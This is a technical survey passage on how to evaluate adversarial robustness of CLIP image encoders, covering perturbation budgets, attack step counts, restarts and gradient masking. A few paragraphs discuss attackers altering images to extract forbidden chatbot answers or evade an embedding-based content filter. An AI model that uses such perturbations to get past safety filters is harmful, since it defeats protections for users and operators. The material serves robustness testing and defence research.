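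M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The curvature term grows with the square of the perturbation, so the estimate becomes less reliable as the budget grows. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *TIMA*, give an error bound for the change in margin between two budgets that grows with the difference of their squares. From 1/255 to 4/255 the budget increases by three times as much as from 1/255 to 2/255, but the bound on the error is five times as large.

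In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the linear estimate with the drops in margin that attacks achieved at 1/255. They classified images with a linear layer trained on top of each frozen encoder, not with class texts. The table gives the median drop over images as a percentage of the median linear estimate.

| Encoder | One step along the clean gradient | Iterative attack |
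|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 92% | 151% |
| ResNet-50 | 8% | 123% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 13% | 107% |

For CLIP, the estimated drop is close to what the iterative attack achieves, but a single step in the assumed direction achieves only 13% of it. Curvature cancels most of the expected drop, and the iterative attack recovers it by changing direction as it goes. The formula can therefore give a reasonable breaking point for CLIP even though it wrongly assumes a straight path to the boundary.

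Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated at a budget of about 1.3/255. They tested small networks on CIFAR-10, many of them trained to have small gradients, so their result may not carry over to large ordinary encoders.

The closest rival can also change during the attack. The model fails as soon as any wrong class overtakes the correct one, so a better estimate takes the minimum over all wrong classes k:

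r(x) ≈ minₖ Mₖ(x) / ‖gₖ‖₁,

where Mₖ is the lead of the correct class over class k and gₖ is the gradient of that lead. In the example, the closest rival was 0.10 behind and the estimated breaking point was 1.3/255. Suppose another class is 0.12 behind but has a gradient norm of 40. It would overtake the correct class at 0.003, or 0.8/255, and the image would already fail at 1/255. Considering only the closest rival can make the estimate too high but never too low.

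### What is particular to CLIP

CLIP's similarity scores vary little between very different images. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), natural images typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to a matching general text such as "an image of a cat", while white noise has a similarity of about 0.25 to the same texts. The margin of 0.10 in the example is therefore large.

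The encoder is fragile because attacks can change its scores by much more than the margins between them. Small margins alone would not make it fragile, since multiplying all the scores by 100 would multiply the margins and the gradients equally and leave every breaking point unchanged. In the experiment by Waseda and colleagues described earlier, an attack lowered the average similarity to the correct text from 0.285 to 0.120, a drop more than three times the gap between a matching photograph and noise.

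An image's breaking point also depends on the list of classes, which the tester chooses. Adding a class text can lower the breaking point but never raise it, because it adds another class the image could be mistaken for. A photograph of a terrier may be far from the boundary when the other classes are ships and lorries, but close to it when they are other breeds of terrier.

It is tempting to blame the similarity of the texts themselves, but the formula for the breaking point suggests a subtler explanation. Let u be the image embedding and t_y and tₖ the embeddings of the correct and rival texts, all scaled to length 1. The lead over class k is the dot product

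Mₖ = u · (t_y − tₖ).

If the two texts are very similar, t_y − tₖ is short, which shrinks the lead and the gradient by the same factor, so the length cancels out of the ratio of lead to gradient. The ratio depends instead on how clearly the image embedding lies on the correct side of the boundary between the two texts, and how easily pixel changes can move it across. Embeddings probably separate car models from each other less clearly than cars from ships, which would explain the early losses on the cars dataset.

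In adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders under attack at 8/255, Ma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.685 between the margin and the similarity of the two classes' texts. They define the margin the other way round, as the rival's score minus the correct class's score, so the negative correlation means that the rival leads by less when the texts are similar. This follows from the geometry, since similar texts must receive similar scores from any image. Ma and colleagues conclude that similar classes suffer more under attack, but their result is weak evidence that images of these classes break sooner.

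The embeddings of the original CLIP encoder also move a long way under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images at 4/255 with 100 steps, trying to move each embedding as far as possible from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The table shows the average squared distance for their ViT-L/14 encoders, with and without the attack.

| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
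|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

These distances are squared, which makes the reduction look larger than it is. Taking square roots gives 30.1 for CLIP, 10.2 for FARE² and 9.0 for FARE⁴, so fine-tuning with FARE cuts the distance to about a third. Compared with FARE⁴, FARE² is closer to the original embedding and more accurate on clean images, but further from the original embedding and less accurate under attack.

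The distances do not predict accuracy across training methods. TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ have nearly the same average zero-shot accuracy at 4/255, though TeCoA⁴'s squared distance is four times as large. Most of that distance is already present on clean images, because TeCoA's training is not designed to preserve the original embedding. A shift in the embedding also does not change the predicted class if the order of the class scores stays the same.

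### Measured breaking points

Direct measurements of r(x) for CLIP encoders are hard to find, but tests at several small budgets give a rough distribution. Huang and colleagues tested 42 ordinary pretrained encoders, including four versions of CLIP, with a 100-step attack and several restarts. Of the images each encoder classified correctly before the attack, the table gives the share it still classified correctly afterward, as a median across the 42 encoders.

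| Budget ε | Images surviving |
|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 56.1% |
| 0.375/255 | 33.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 17.8% |
| 0.75/255 | 4.7% |
| 1/255 | 1.3% |

For a typical encoder in this group, half of the breaking points lie below about 0.3/255 and nearly all lie below 1/255. Tests at whole multiples of 1/255 therefore miss almost the entire decline of an ordinary encoder, so the encoder appears to collapse all at once.

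CLIP is among the more fragile encoders in this group. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, CLIP ViT-B/16 kept 7.8% of its correct predictions under a 100-step attack, while DINO ViT-S/16, trained on images without labels or text, kept 80.5%. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, six times the budget used here.

### Why fine-tuning helps only up to a point

Adversarial fine-tuning raises the budget needed to break an image, but usually not far above the budget used in training. The next table shows the budget at which each encoder's average accuracy falls to half its clean value. These budgets are estimates, linearly interpolated from the accuracies in the previous section.

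| Encoder | Training budget | Accuracy halves at about |
|---|---|---|
| FARE, ViT-B/32 (Xing and colleagues) | 1/255 | 0.8/255 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 (Schlarmann and colleagues) | 1/255 | 1.4/255 |
| Hierarchical method, ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 1.8/255 |
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 (Schlarmann and colleagues) | 1/255 | 2.0/255 |
| FARE², ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | 2.8/255 |
| TeCoA², ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | 3.6/255 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 (Schlarmann and colleagues) | 4/255 | 3.6/255 |
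| FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴, ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | above 4/255 |

The linear estimate helps to explain the pattern. Training on attacked images minimises the largest loss within the budget, which is approximately

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁.

To first order, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on large gradients. The training budget sets the weight of that penalty, so training at 1/255 penalizes large gradients a quarter as heavily as training at 4/255. Huang and colleagues compared four robust encoders, one of them a CLIP ViT-L/14, with ordinary encoders of the same architecture. In every pair, the main difference was the robust encoder's larger margin relative to its gradient, which raises the estimated breaking point.

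Training also doesn't directly constrain the encoder's behaviour outside the budget. Suppose a fine-tuned encoder still has a margin of 0.03 on an image after the worst attack at 1/255, and the gradient norm there is 10. A further perturbation of about 0.003, or 0.8/255, removes that margin, so the image breaks at about 1.8/255. This can happen without the encoder suddenly becoming fragile at the edge of its training budget.

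Ma and colleagues found evidence for this when they tracked TeCoA encoders during training at 1/255. At each stage, they compared margins under attack at 1/255 with margins at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For most images, the differences stayed roughly constant from epoch to epoch, so further training did little to slow the loss of margin beyond 1/255.

Their method, TIMA, allows this loss but trains the encoder to give the correct class a larger lead, and also spreads the class texts further apart. Ma and colleagues report that an encoder trained this way at 1/255 averages 21.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 8.4% for TeCoA. These figures are probably too high, because the same attack left the original CLIP with 31.4% accuracy on STL-10 at 8/255, whereas the 100-step attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced a larger CLIP encoder to 0.0% on that dataset at only 2/255.

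## Which perturbation budget is the right one to test?

The right perturbation budget depends on who the attacker is, what the images show and how robust the encoders are, so no single value suits every test. Researchers have attacked CLIP encoders at budgets from 0.25/255 to 64/255. The most common budgets, 1/255 to 8/255, come partly from earlier work on other models and smaller images.

### Where the usual budgets come from

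The budget of 8/255 goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who trained and attacked networks at that level on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels across. They chose the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, and called for more comprehensive measures of it than the ℓ∞ limit. They used a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255, for the handwritten digits of MNIST. That would badly damage a photograph, but MNIST digits are almost pure white strokes on black. The largest permitted change leaves a black pixel no brighter than 0.3 and a white one no darker than 0.7, so the digit stays legible.

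Croce and colleagues took the perturbation budgets for the RobustBench leaderboards from earlier work, using 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues called 4/255 standard for ImageNet.

Halving the budget from 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 4/255 on ImageNet does not make the two tests equally hard. A 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so 4/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 6.1, compared with 1.7 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Under the rough √d rule from the previous section, matching the CIFAR-10 test would take one-seventh of its budget, or about 1.1/255. Image size also varies between tests of CLIP on CIFAR-10. Schlarmann and colleagues attack the images at their original size, while other teams enlarge them to 224 by 224 pixels first, which gives the attacker far more values to change at the same ε.

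Mao and colleagues, who first adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, used a much smaller training budget (1/255, according to Schlarmann and colleagues). Attacks of that size leave the original CLIP with almost no accuracy, so the budget was demanding enough for a first attempt.

Later papers kept 1/255 for comparison with TeCoA and added larger budgets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, introduced PMG-AFT, which penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions. They ran their main comparison at 1/255 and repeated it at 2/255 and 4/255, with equal training and test budgets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) has a "light" setting at 1/255, taken from TeCoA, and a stronger one at 2/255, taken from FARE. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (2025)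 plots results from 1/255 to 4/255. Xing and colleagues give full results at 1/255 and test 2/255 and 4/255 as stronger attacks.

The largest budget tested on vision-language image encoders is usually 4/255. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports results at 4/255 in an appendix on larger budgets. Ma and colleagues test up to 8/255, which they call large. For image classifiers, however, 4/255 is the ordinary setting on ImageNet and 8/255 is the ordinary setting on CIFAR-10.

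### Can a person see the change?

The strictest criterion is that nobody should notice the change. Schlarmann and colleagues judge that 2/255 meets this criterion and that 4/255 is borderline. Visibility also depends on the image, and a 4/255 change is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

The ℓ∞ limit is only a rough measure of how different two images look to people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that pixel-based distances capture the similarity of image content poorly, and that distances between embeddings do better. It uses a dataset in which people judged which of two images looked more like a third. The ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 matched the human choice in 85.1% of cases, and a version fine-tuned with FARE matched it in 91.1%.

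A budget measured in embedding distance might therefore match human perception more closely, but the encoder that measures the distance can be fooled. When Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues altered the third image by up to 4/255, the ordinary encoder's agreement with people fell to 0.0% and the fine-tuned encoder's to 71.8%. The advantage of the ℓ∞ limit is that anyone can check it exactly.

Croce and colleagues apply a looser criterion in RobustBench, under which the change may be visible but the true label should stay the same. This criterion cannot hold at a budget of ε if two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, because the image halfway between them is within ε of both and no classifier can give it both labels. The budget must therefore stay below half the distance between the closest images of different classes.

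As Mądry and colleagues note, a budget above half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. Smaller budgets can erase fainter details. With a budget of ε, an attacker can make all the pixels in a region equal if their values span no more than 2ε. This removes contrasts of up to 8 levels out of 255 at a budget of 4/255, and up to 128 levels at 64/255. The outline of a ship against the sky may remain visible under a budget that erases the texture of a tissue sample, so the largest budget that preserves labels probably differs between datasets.

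Human judgement has to settle the cases in between. Mądry and colleagues looked at MNIST digits altered by an ℓ2 distance of 4.5 and thought that some could confuse a person, although their network was still quite accurate at that distance. When people can no longer agree on the class of an altered image, a classifier's "error" on it is weak evidence about its robustness.

### Who is the attacker?

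A perturbation needs to be invisible only if the attacker has to hide it from people. Schlarmann and colleagues have such an attacker in mind when they test LLaVA at 2/255 and 4/255, a third party who spreads altered images to mislead unsuspecting users, for example by sending them to a fraudulent website. A user who alters an image to get forbidden answers from a chatbot only needs to fool the model, so the budgets of 16/255 to 64/255 in the preliminary tests of harmful requests described earlier fit this kind of attacker.

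Someone trying to get an unsafe image past a content filter can let it look slightly damaged, but its intended audience must still recognise what it shows. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues built a filter that compares the embedding of each new image with those of known examples. They had fine-tuned the encoders at 4/255 but attacked the filter at 8/255 to make unsafe images pass as safe. Accuracy on the attacked images was 75% with their robust CLIP encoder and below 40% with the competing similarity measures.

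An attacker who must send an ordinary file also faces a lower limit, because rounding to whole levels cancels any change smaller than half a level. The budgets of 0.25/255 and 0.375/255 in the previous section fall below this limit, so the attacker can't use them directly, though they help locate the breaking points of fragile encoders.

Even an invisible change to an image can seriously harm the performance of a system built on the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the captioning and question-answering attacks described earlier on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, using 500 images from each of the four datasets. The table gives the average scores.

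| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

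With the original encoder, both systems fail almost completely at 2/255, so a test at 4/255 reveals little more. FARE⁴ improves robustness a lot, but at 2/255 LLaVA still loses 44% of its clean score to changes that its users can't see. At 4/255 the loss rises to 60%. An operator worried about hidden attacks would learn most from the result at 2/255.

The drop in score at a given budget also depends on the model the encoder is part of. With the same FARE⁴ encoder at 2/255, LLaVA keeps 56% of its clean score and OpenFlamingo 39%. A budget that seems acceptable for one model may therefore be too damaging for another.

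### Which budgets tell encoders apart?

A test meant to compare encoders needs a budget at which their scores differ. If the budget is too small, every encoder scores close to its clean accuracy, and if it is too large, every encoder scores close to zero. The useful range depends on the dataset, as the results of Schlarmann and colleagues for their four fine-tuned ViT-L/14 encoders show:

| Dataset | Lowest and highest accuracy at 2/255 | Gap | Lowest and highest accuracy at 4/255 | Gap |
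|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 86.7 to 90.1 | 3.4 | 61.7 to 74.4 | 12.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 17.9 to 30.0 | 12.1 | 4.8 to 12.7 | 7.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 5.0 to 8.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 2.0 |

On STL-10, a budget of 4/255 separates the encoders much better than 2/255, while on cars 2/255 separates them much better. Aircraft are hard enough that neither budget separates the encoders well, and a budget of 1/255 or less would probably be more informative.

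Smaller encoders trained at 1/255 fall close to zero robust accuracy at smaller budgets. Xing and colleagues compared TeCoA, PMG-AFT and two versions of AdvFLYP, averaging over 14 datasets and three attacks. The best and worst methods differed by 5.4 points at 1/255, 4.0 at 2/255 and 1.9 at 4/255, where all four scored between 4.0% and 5.9%.

Scores near zero still show some differences between encoders. In relative terms, the best encoder's accuracy was 16% higher than the worst one's at 1/255 and 48% higher at 4/255, although the absolute difference shrank. However, a low average may come mostly from a few datasets. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, four encoders average between 2.31% and 8.65% over 15 zero-shot datasets under PGD-100 at 4/255. The paper's own method has the highest average, and 84% of its total comes from CIFAR-10, STL-10, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256.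 It scores below 3% on nine of the other 11 datasets, so the average at this budget mostly measures robustness on common objects.

Stronger encoders need to be tested at larger budgets. The adversarially pre-trained ΔCLIP keeps 80% of its clean ImageNet accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Measuring a difference between two encoders of that strength may require 8/255, at least on the easier datasets.

### One standard budget or several?

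A standard budget lets researchers compare results that different teams produced years apart. Croce and colleagues could rank more than 120 evaluations on their leaderboards because every entry on a given leaderboard faced the same budget and the same attacks. They also criticised an earlier benchmark for testing models under threat models other than the ones used in training, and for using excessively large perturbations. A fixed budget gives developers a known target and prevents them from reporting only the budget at which their method performs best. It also saves computation, since every extra budget requires another run of AutoAttack, which is computationally intensive on a large encoder.

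The main danger of a single test budget is that developers will optimise for it. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network at a range of budgets and found that its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the training budget of 0.3. A test at 0.3 alone would not have shown this drop. Similarly, the CLIP method TGA-ZSR scored well at 1/255 under PGD-10 and badly at 2/255.

It is also hard to choose one budget for all CLIP encoders. At 1/255, the test would be too easy for the strongest encoders on simple datasets. At 4/255, many ViT-B/32 encoders would score close to zero. A compromise at 2/255 would match the invisibility criterion, but it would be a poor test of a content filter whose attackers can accept visible damage to the image.

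Croce and colleagues use several standards. They set different ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR and ImageNet, and they maintain separate leaderboards for ℓ2 attacks and common image corruptions. They also describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. To make their results comparable, teams only need to test at least one budget in common. They can then add smaller budgets for fragile encoders and larger ones for attackers who don't need to hide their changes.

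## What does each extra attack step do?

Each extra attack step improves the search for an image that makes the encoder fail. The perturbation budget alone determines which images the attack may use, so extra steps don't change the encoder's true robust accuracy, though a larger budget can lower it. The measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and more steps can bring it closer.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the measured and true values obscurity. They define it as the average loss under the worst permitted change minus the average loss that a particular attack achieves. If the loss is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 for a correct one, this becomes

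obscurity = measured robust accuracy − true robust accuracy.

Suppose an encoder's true robust accuracy at 4/255 is 30%, and PGD-10 measures 36%. The 6-point gap is called obscurity. PGD-100 might measure 31%, but no number of steps can bring the figure below 30% unless the budget also increases, for example to 5/255. Uesato and colleagues point out that ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, while an attack always overestimates the model's robustness. Testing more images doesn't remove that error.

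*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots the two settings separately because they have different effects. One curve shows accuracy against the perturbation budget, and the other shows accuracy against attack strength, measured for example by the number of iterations.

### Why one step is not enough

The gradient changes as the attack moves. Take an imaginary image with just two pixel values. Let a and b be the changes to them, in units of 1/255, and suppose the margin is

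M = 6 − 2a − b + 0.6ab.

Because of the last term, the effect of each change depends on the other. The attack lowers the margin directly, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. Each step raises pixel values where the margin's gradient is negative and lowers them where it is positive.

| Step | a | b | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
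| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1.4 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −2.0 | +1.4 | −2.0 |

At the start both gradients are negative, so the attack raises both values. After two steps the gradient for b has changed sign, so the attack starts to lower b. On the fourth step the margin becomes negative and the image is misclassified.

A single step of 4/255 along the first gradient would reach a = 4 and b = 4. The margin estimated from that gradient is −6, but the actual margin is 3.6, so the image is still classified correctly. In the measurements by Huang and colleagues described earlier, one step also lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's margin by far less than estimated.

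In the example, four more steps lower b to −4 and the margin to −7.6, the lowest margin possible within the budget. Further steps change neither value.

### Local minima and restarts

If the same attack starts at a = −3 and b = 4, the gradient for a is +0.4, so the attack lowers a to −4. The gradient for b is negative, but b is already at its upper limit. From a = −4 and b = 4, each further step would move both values past their limits, so projection returns them to the same point. The margin there is 0.4, so the image counts as robust, even though the attack from the centre broke it in four steps. Because this point is a local minimum of the margin, the attack needs a new starting point rather than more steps.

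Random restarts address this problem. If a random start leads to an adversarial image with probability p, then r independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^r. Ten starts therefore miss the adversarial image 11% of the time when p = 0.2 and 90% of the time when p = 0.01. Ten runs of ten steps need as many gradients as one run of 100 steps. The longer run is more useful if the attack is still making progress, and restarts are more useful if it is stuck.

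Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from many random starts, up to 100,000. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had similar losses. This suggests that local optima are common but most are about equally good, at least for those networks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) still recommends restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because they explore more of the input space. This advice is compatible with the earlier result because, when an image's worst margin is close to zero, a small difference between two local minima can decide whether the image is misclassified.

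### Flat and misleading gradients

Extra attack steps have no effect when the gradient is zero. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the encoder receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is then also zero, so the image is unchanged after one step or 10,000, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

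Researchers call this gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues stress that it can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the number of adversarial images. In the rounding example, a change that pushes enough pixel values over a threshold may still fool the encoder.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes gradient masking. Some use operations, such as rounding, that have no useful derivative. Others add randomness, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Others use long chains of computations that make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Nine defences from one 2018 conference were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven of them relied on these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while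 staying within the budgets that each defence was supposed to withstand.

Their remedies repair the gradient before increasing the number of steps. If a defence rounds the image's values, the attack applies the rounding in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is only approximate, so this attack often needs more steps than usual. If a defence is randomised, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

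Several results should make a tester suspect masking:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients beats a white-box attack.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that PGD misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- Some images survive even with no limit on the change.

Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in the networks that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders use the same basic training method, which is a reason to expect their gradients to be useful too, but each encoder still needs to be checked for masking.

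### How budget, step size and step count interact

With a step size of α, k steps can move a pixel value by at most kα. An attack that starts from the original image therefore needs at least ε/α steps to move a value to the edge of the permitted range. Moving a value from one edge to the other takes at least 2ε/α steps. The next table applies this to PGD-10 with α = 1/255. Its last column gives the number of initial steps that can move a value in the wrong direction and still leave enough steps to reach the correct edge by the tenth.

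| Budget ε | Steps from centre to edge | Steps from edge to edge | Largest change after 10 steps | Wrong first steps it can make up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 2 | 1/255 | 8 |
| 2/255 | 2 | 4 | 2/255 | 6 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 8 | 4/255 | 3 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 16 | 8/255 | 1 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 32 | 10/255 | edge out of reach |

With a budget of 1/255, the attack has plenty of steps in which to change direction. At 8/255, a pixel value that moves the wrong way for two steps can't reach the correct edge of the budget. At 16/255, no value can reach the edge at all. A run from the original image would produce exactly the same altered images at 16/255, 24/255 and 32/255, because the projection would never change a value. Raising ε while keeping α and k fixed therefore weakens the search as the budget grows, and the robustness curve is flat beyond 10/255 because the attack can't use the extra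 budget, regardless of the encoder.

A random start doesn't solve the problem, because at a budget of 16/255 a value has only a 31% chance of starting within ten steps of a given edge of its range.

One solution is to scale the step size with the budget. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested MNIST networks at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 with 40 steps of 2ε/40 each, just enough for a pixel value to cross its whole allowed range. For ten steps, the same rule gives a step size of 0.8/255 at a budget of 4/255 and 3.2/255 at 16/255. But larger steps follow a curved path less closely, as with the single step of 4/255 in the two-pixel example. A large budget therefore needs more steps as well as larger ones to keep the search equally fine.

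The effect of adding steps depends on how the step size α is set. If α is fixed, extra steps first let the attack move further and then allow more corrections to its direction. If α = 2ε/k, extra steps divide the same total distance into smaller moves.

### Step sizes in published CLIP tests

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 datasets using PGD-10 with a step size of 1/255 and perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. The attack could reach the edge of the budget with nine steps to spare at 1/255 and six at 4/255. Average accuracy for a TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 fell from 26.5% at the smaller budget to 6.5% at the larger. The search was less thorough at 4/255, so any resulting error probably understates the fall. The researchers also tested a budget of 8/255, where the same step size would leave only two steps after reaching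 the edge.

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) used PGD-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. If the step size were 1/255 throughout, ten steps would be too few to reach the edge of the budget at 16/255, 24/255 and 32/255. That would matter little for the fine-tuned encoders in the comparison. TeCoA, for example, had only 0.40% accuracy left at 8/255 and 0.12% at 16/255, so a stronger attack could hardly lower its accuracy further. The shortfall would matter much more for an encoder such as ΔCLIP, which keeps most of its ImageNet accuracy at 4/255.

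For its main tests at 4/255, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) used PGD-100 with a step size of 1/255, which is 25 times the number of steps needed to reach the edge of the budget. The paper also compares a "weak" attack, PGD-1 at 1/255, with a "strong" one, PGD-100 at 4/255. On Caltech-101, the accuracy of an existing test-time defence was 78.8% under the weak attack and 26.3% under the strong one. Both the budget and the number of steps changed, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

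Separating the effects of the budget and the number of steps would require two more tests, PGD-100 at 1/255 and PGD-1 at 4/255. The one-step test at 4/255 should use a step size of 4/255, because a single step of 1/255 from the original image produces the same altered image under either budget.

AutoAttack avoids much of this arithmetic by choosing its own step sizes.

### When the curve flattens

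As the number of steps grows, accuracy usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. Early steps cause errors on fragile images, and later steps cause errors on images that require a longer or less direct path. An attack has converged when further steps no longer change its result.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the defence. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of iterations and trying smaller steps. A simple version of this check is to double the step count on the same images. If going from 100 to 200 steps makes the model misclassify two more images out of 1,000, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, and the tester can judge whether that matters for the comparison.

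A plateau is necessary but not sufficient evidence that an attack is strong. An attack that is still breaking images has not finished its search, but a weak attack can level off too. The rounding defence gives a perfectly flat curve from the first step, and the run that got stuck at a = −4 and b = 4 had also converged. A step size that is too large can also produce a plateau. If the margin is lowest when a pixel value changes by 2.5/255, steps of 1/255 may keep alternating between 2/255 and 3/255 without ever reaching it.

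Even with unlimited steps, the best attack on one model may not fool another. Uesato and colleagues discuss tests with this weakness, which alter images to attack one model, such as an undefended classifier, and then pass them to another, such as the same classifier with a defence in front of it. They reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet defence, a denoiser that cleans images before classification, from 75% to 0% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 by attacking it more effectively.

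A plateau is therefore more convincing if it stays at the same level when the tester changes the step size, the starting points or the loss. Attacks that don't use the exact gradient are a further check. Uesato and colleagues used one that estimates the gradient from the loss at pairs of nearby images, which can work where the exact gradient is zero or misleading.

### Keeping the best image or the last one

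Measured accuracy can rise with more steps if the tester checks only the last altered image of each run. Suppose an image's margin over five steps is 0.03, 0.01, −0.005, 0.002 and −0.01. PGD-3 and PGD-5 succeed because they end on a negative margin, but PGD-4 fails. The image therefore counts as an error after three steps and as correct after four, although the encoder hasn't changed.

If the tester instead counts an image as broken once any step has produced a misclassification, every image that PGD-3 breaks stays broken under PGD-4. In symbols, the image survives k steps only if

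min(M₀, M₁, …, Mₖ) > 0,

where Mⱼ is the margin after step j. Adding another term can lower this minimum but never raise it, so accuracy can't increase with k.

The tester needs to save a misclassified image when it appears, because the image with the highest loss may be classified correctly. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and another class 0.45. The image is misclassified, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. If a later step lowers the correct class to 0.30 and no other class exceeds 0.29, the loss rises to 1.20 but the prediction is correct again.

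The guarantee also requires the longer run to continue the shorter one, with the same starting point and step size. If the step size depends on the number of steps k, as in α = 2ε/k, a 20-step attack follows a different path from a 10-step attack and may fail on an image that the shorter one broke. Counting an image as broken if either run succeeds restores the guarantee.

Testers can also carry adversarial images over from smaller budgets to larger ones, since an image permitted at 1/255 is also permitted at 4/255. Measured robustness then never rises as the budget grows. Malik and colleagues report 58.5% accuracy for their test-time defence at 1/255 and 61.0% at 4/255, using attacks computed without the defence. Apart from random variation in the defence, true robust accuracy is at most 58.5% at 1/255 and can't be higher at 4/255, so the 4/255 figure is at least about 2.5 points too high.

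## How much does the measured accuracy change when the attack runs longer?

Raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 200 can lower an encoder's measured accuracy by more than 50 percentage points or by almost nothing. The largest drops occur in encoders not trained to resist attacks, though the effect varies widely among them. For adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders attacked at the perturbation budget used in their training, the evidence is less direct, but most of it suggests a drop of one or two percentage points.

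### From 10 steps to 200

Huang and colleagues ran short and long attacks on the 42 ordinary encoders described earlier. The linear layers on top of the encoders classified images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All encoders were tested on the same 994 images, and each classified between 851 and 975 of them correctly before any attack. Survival here means the share of those correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

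The main experiment compared two attacks that differed only in the number of steps, 10 or 200, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Huang and colleagues chose a small budget so that the short attack would leave enough correctly classified images for the long one to break. Both attacks used two step sizes, a quarter and a tenth of the budget, with five runs for each. For every image, the team kept the run that lowered the margin most.

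Accuracy falls steeply with more attack steps for some ordinary encoders but not for others. For a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs, survival fell from 60.1% to 8.4%. CLIP's image encoder with the same architecture lost 17.6 points, and DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0. Of the 42 encoders, 13 lost less than 10 points and 12 lost at least 30.

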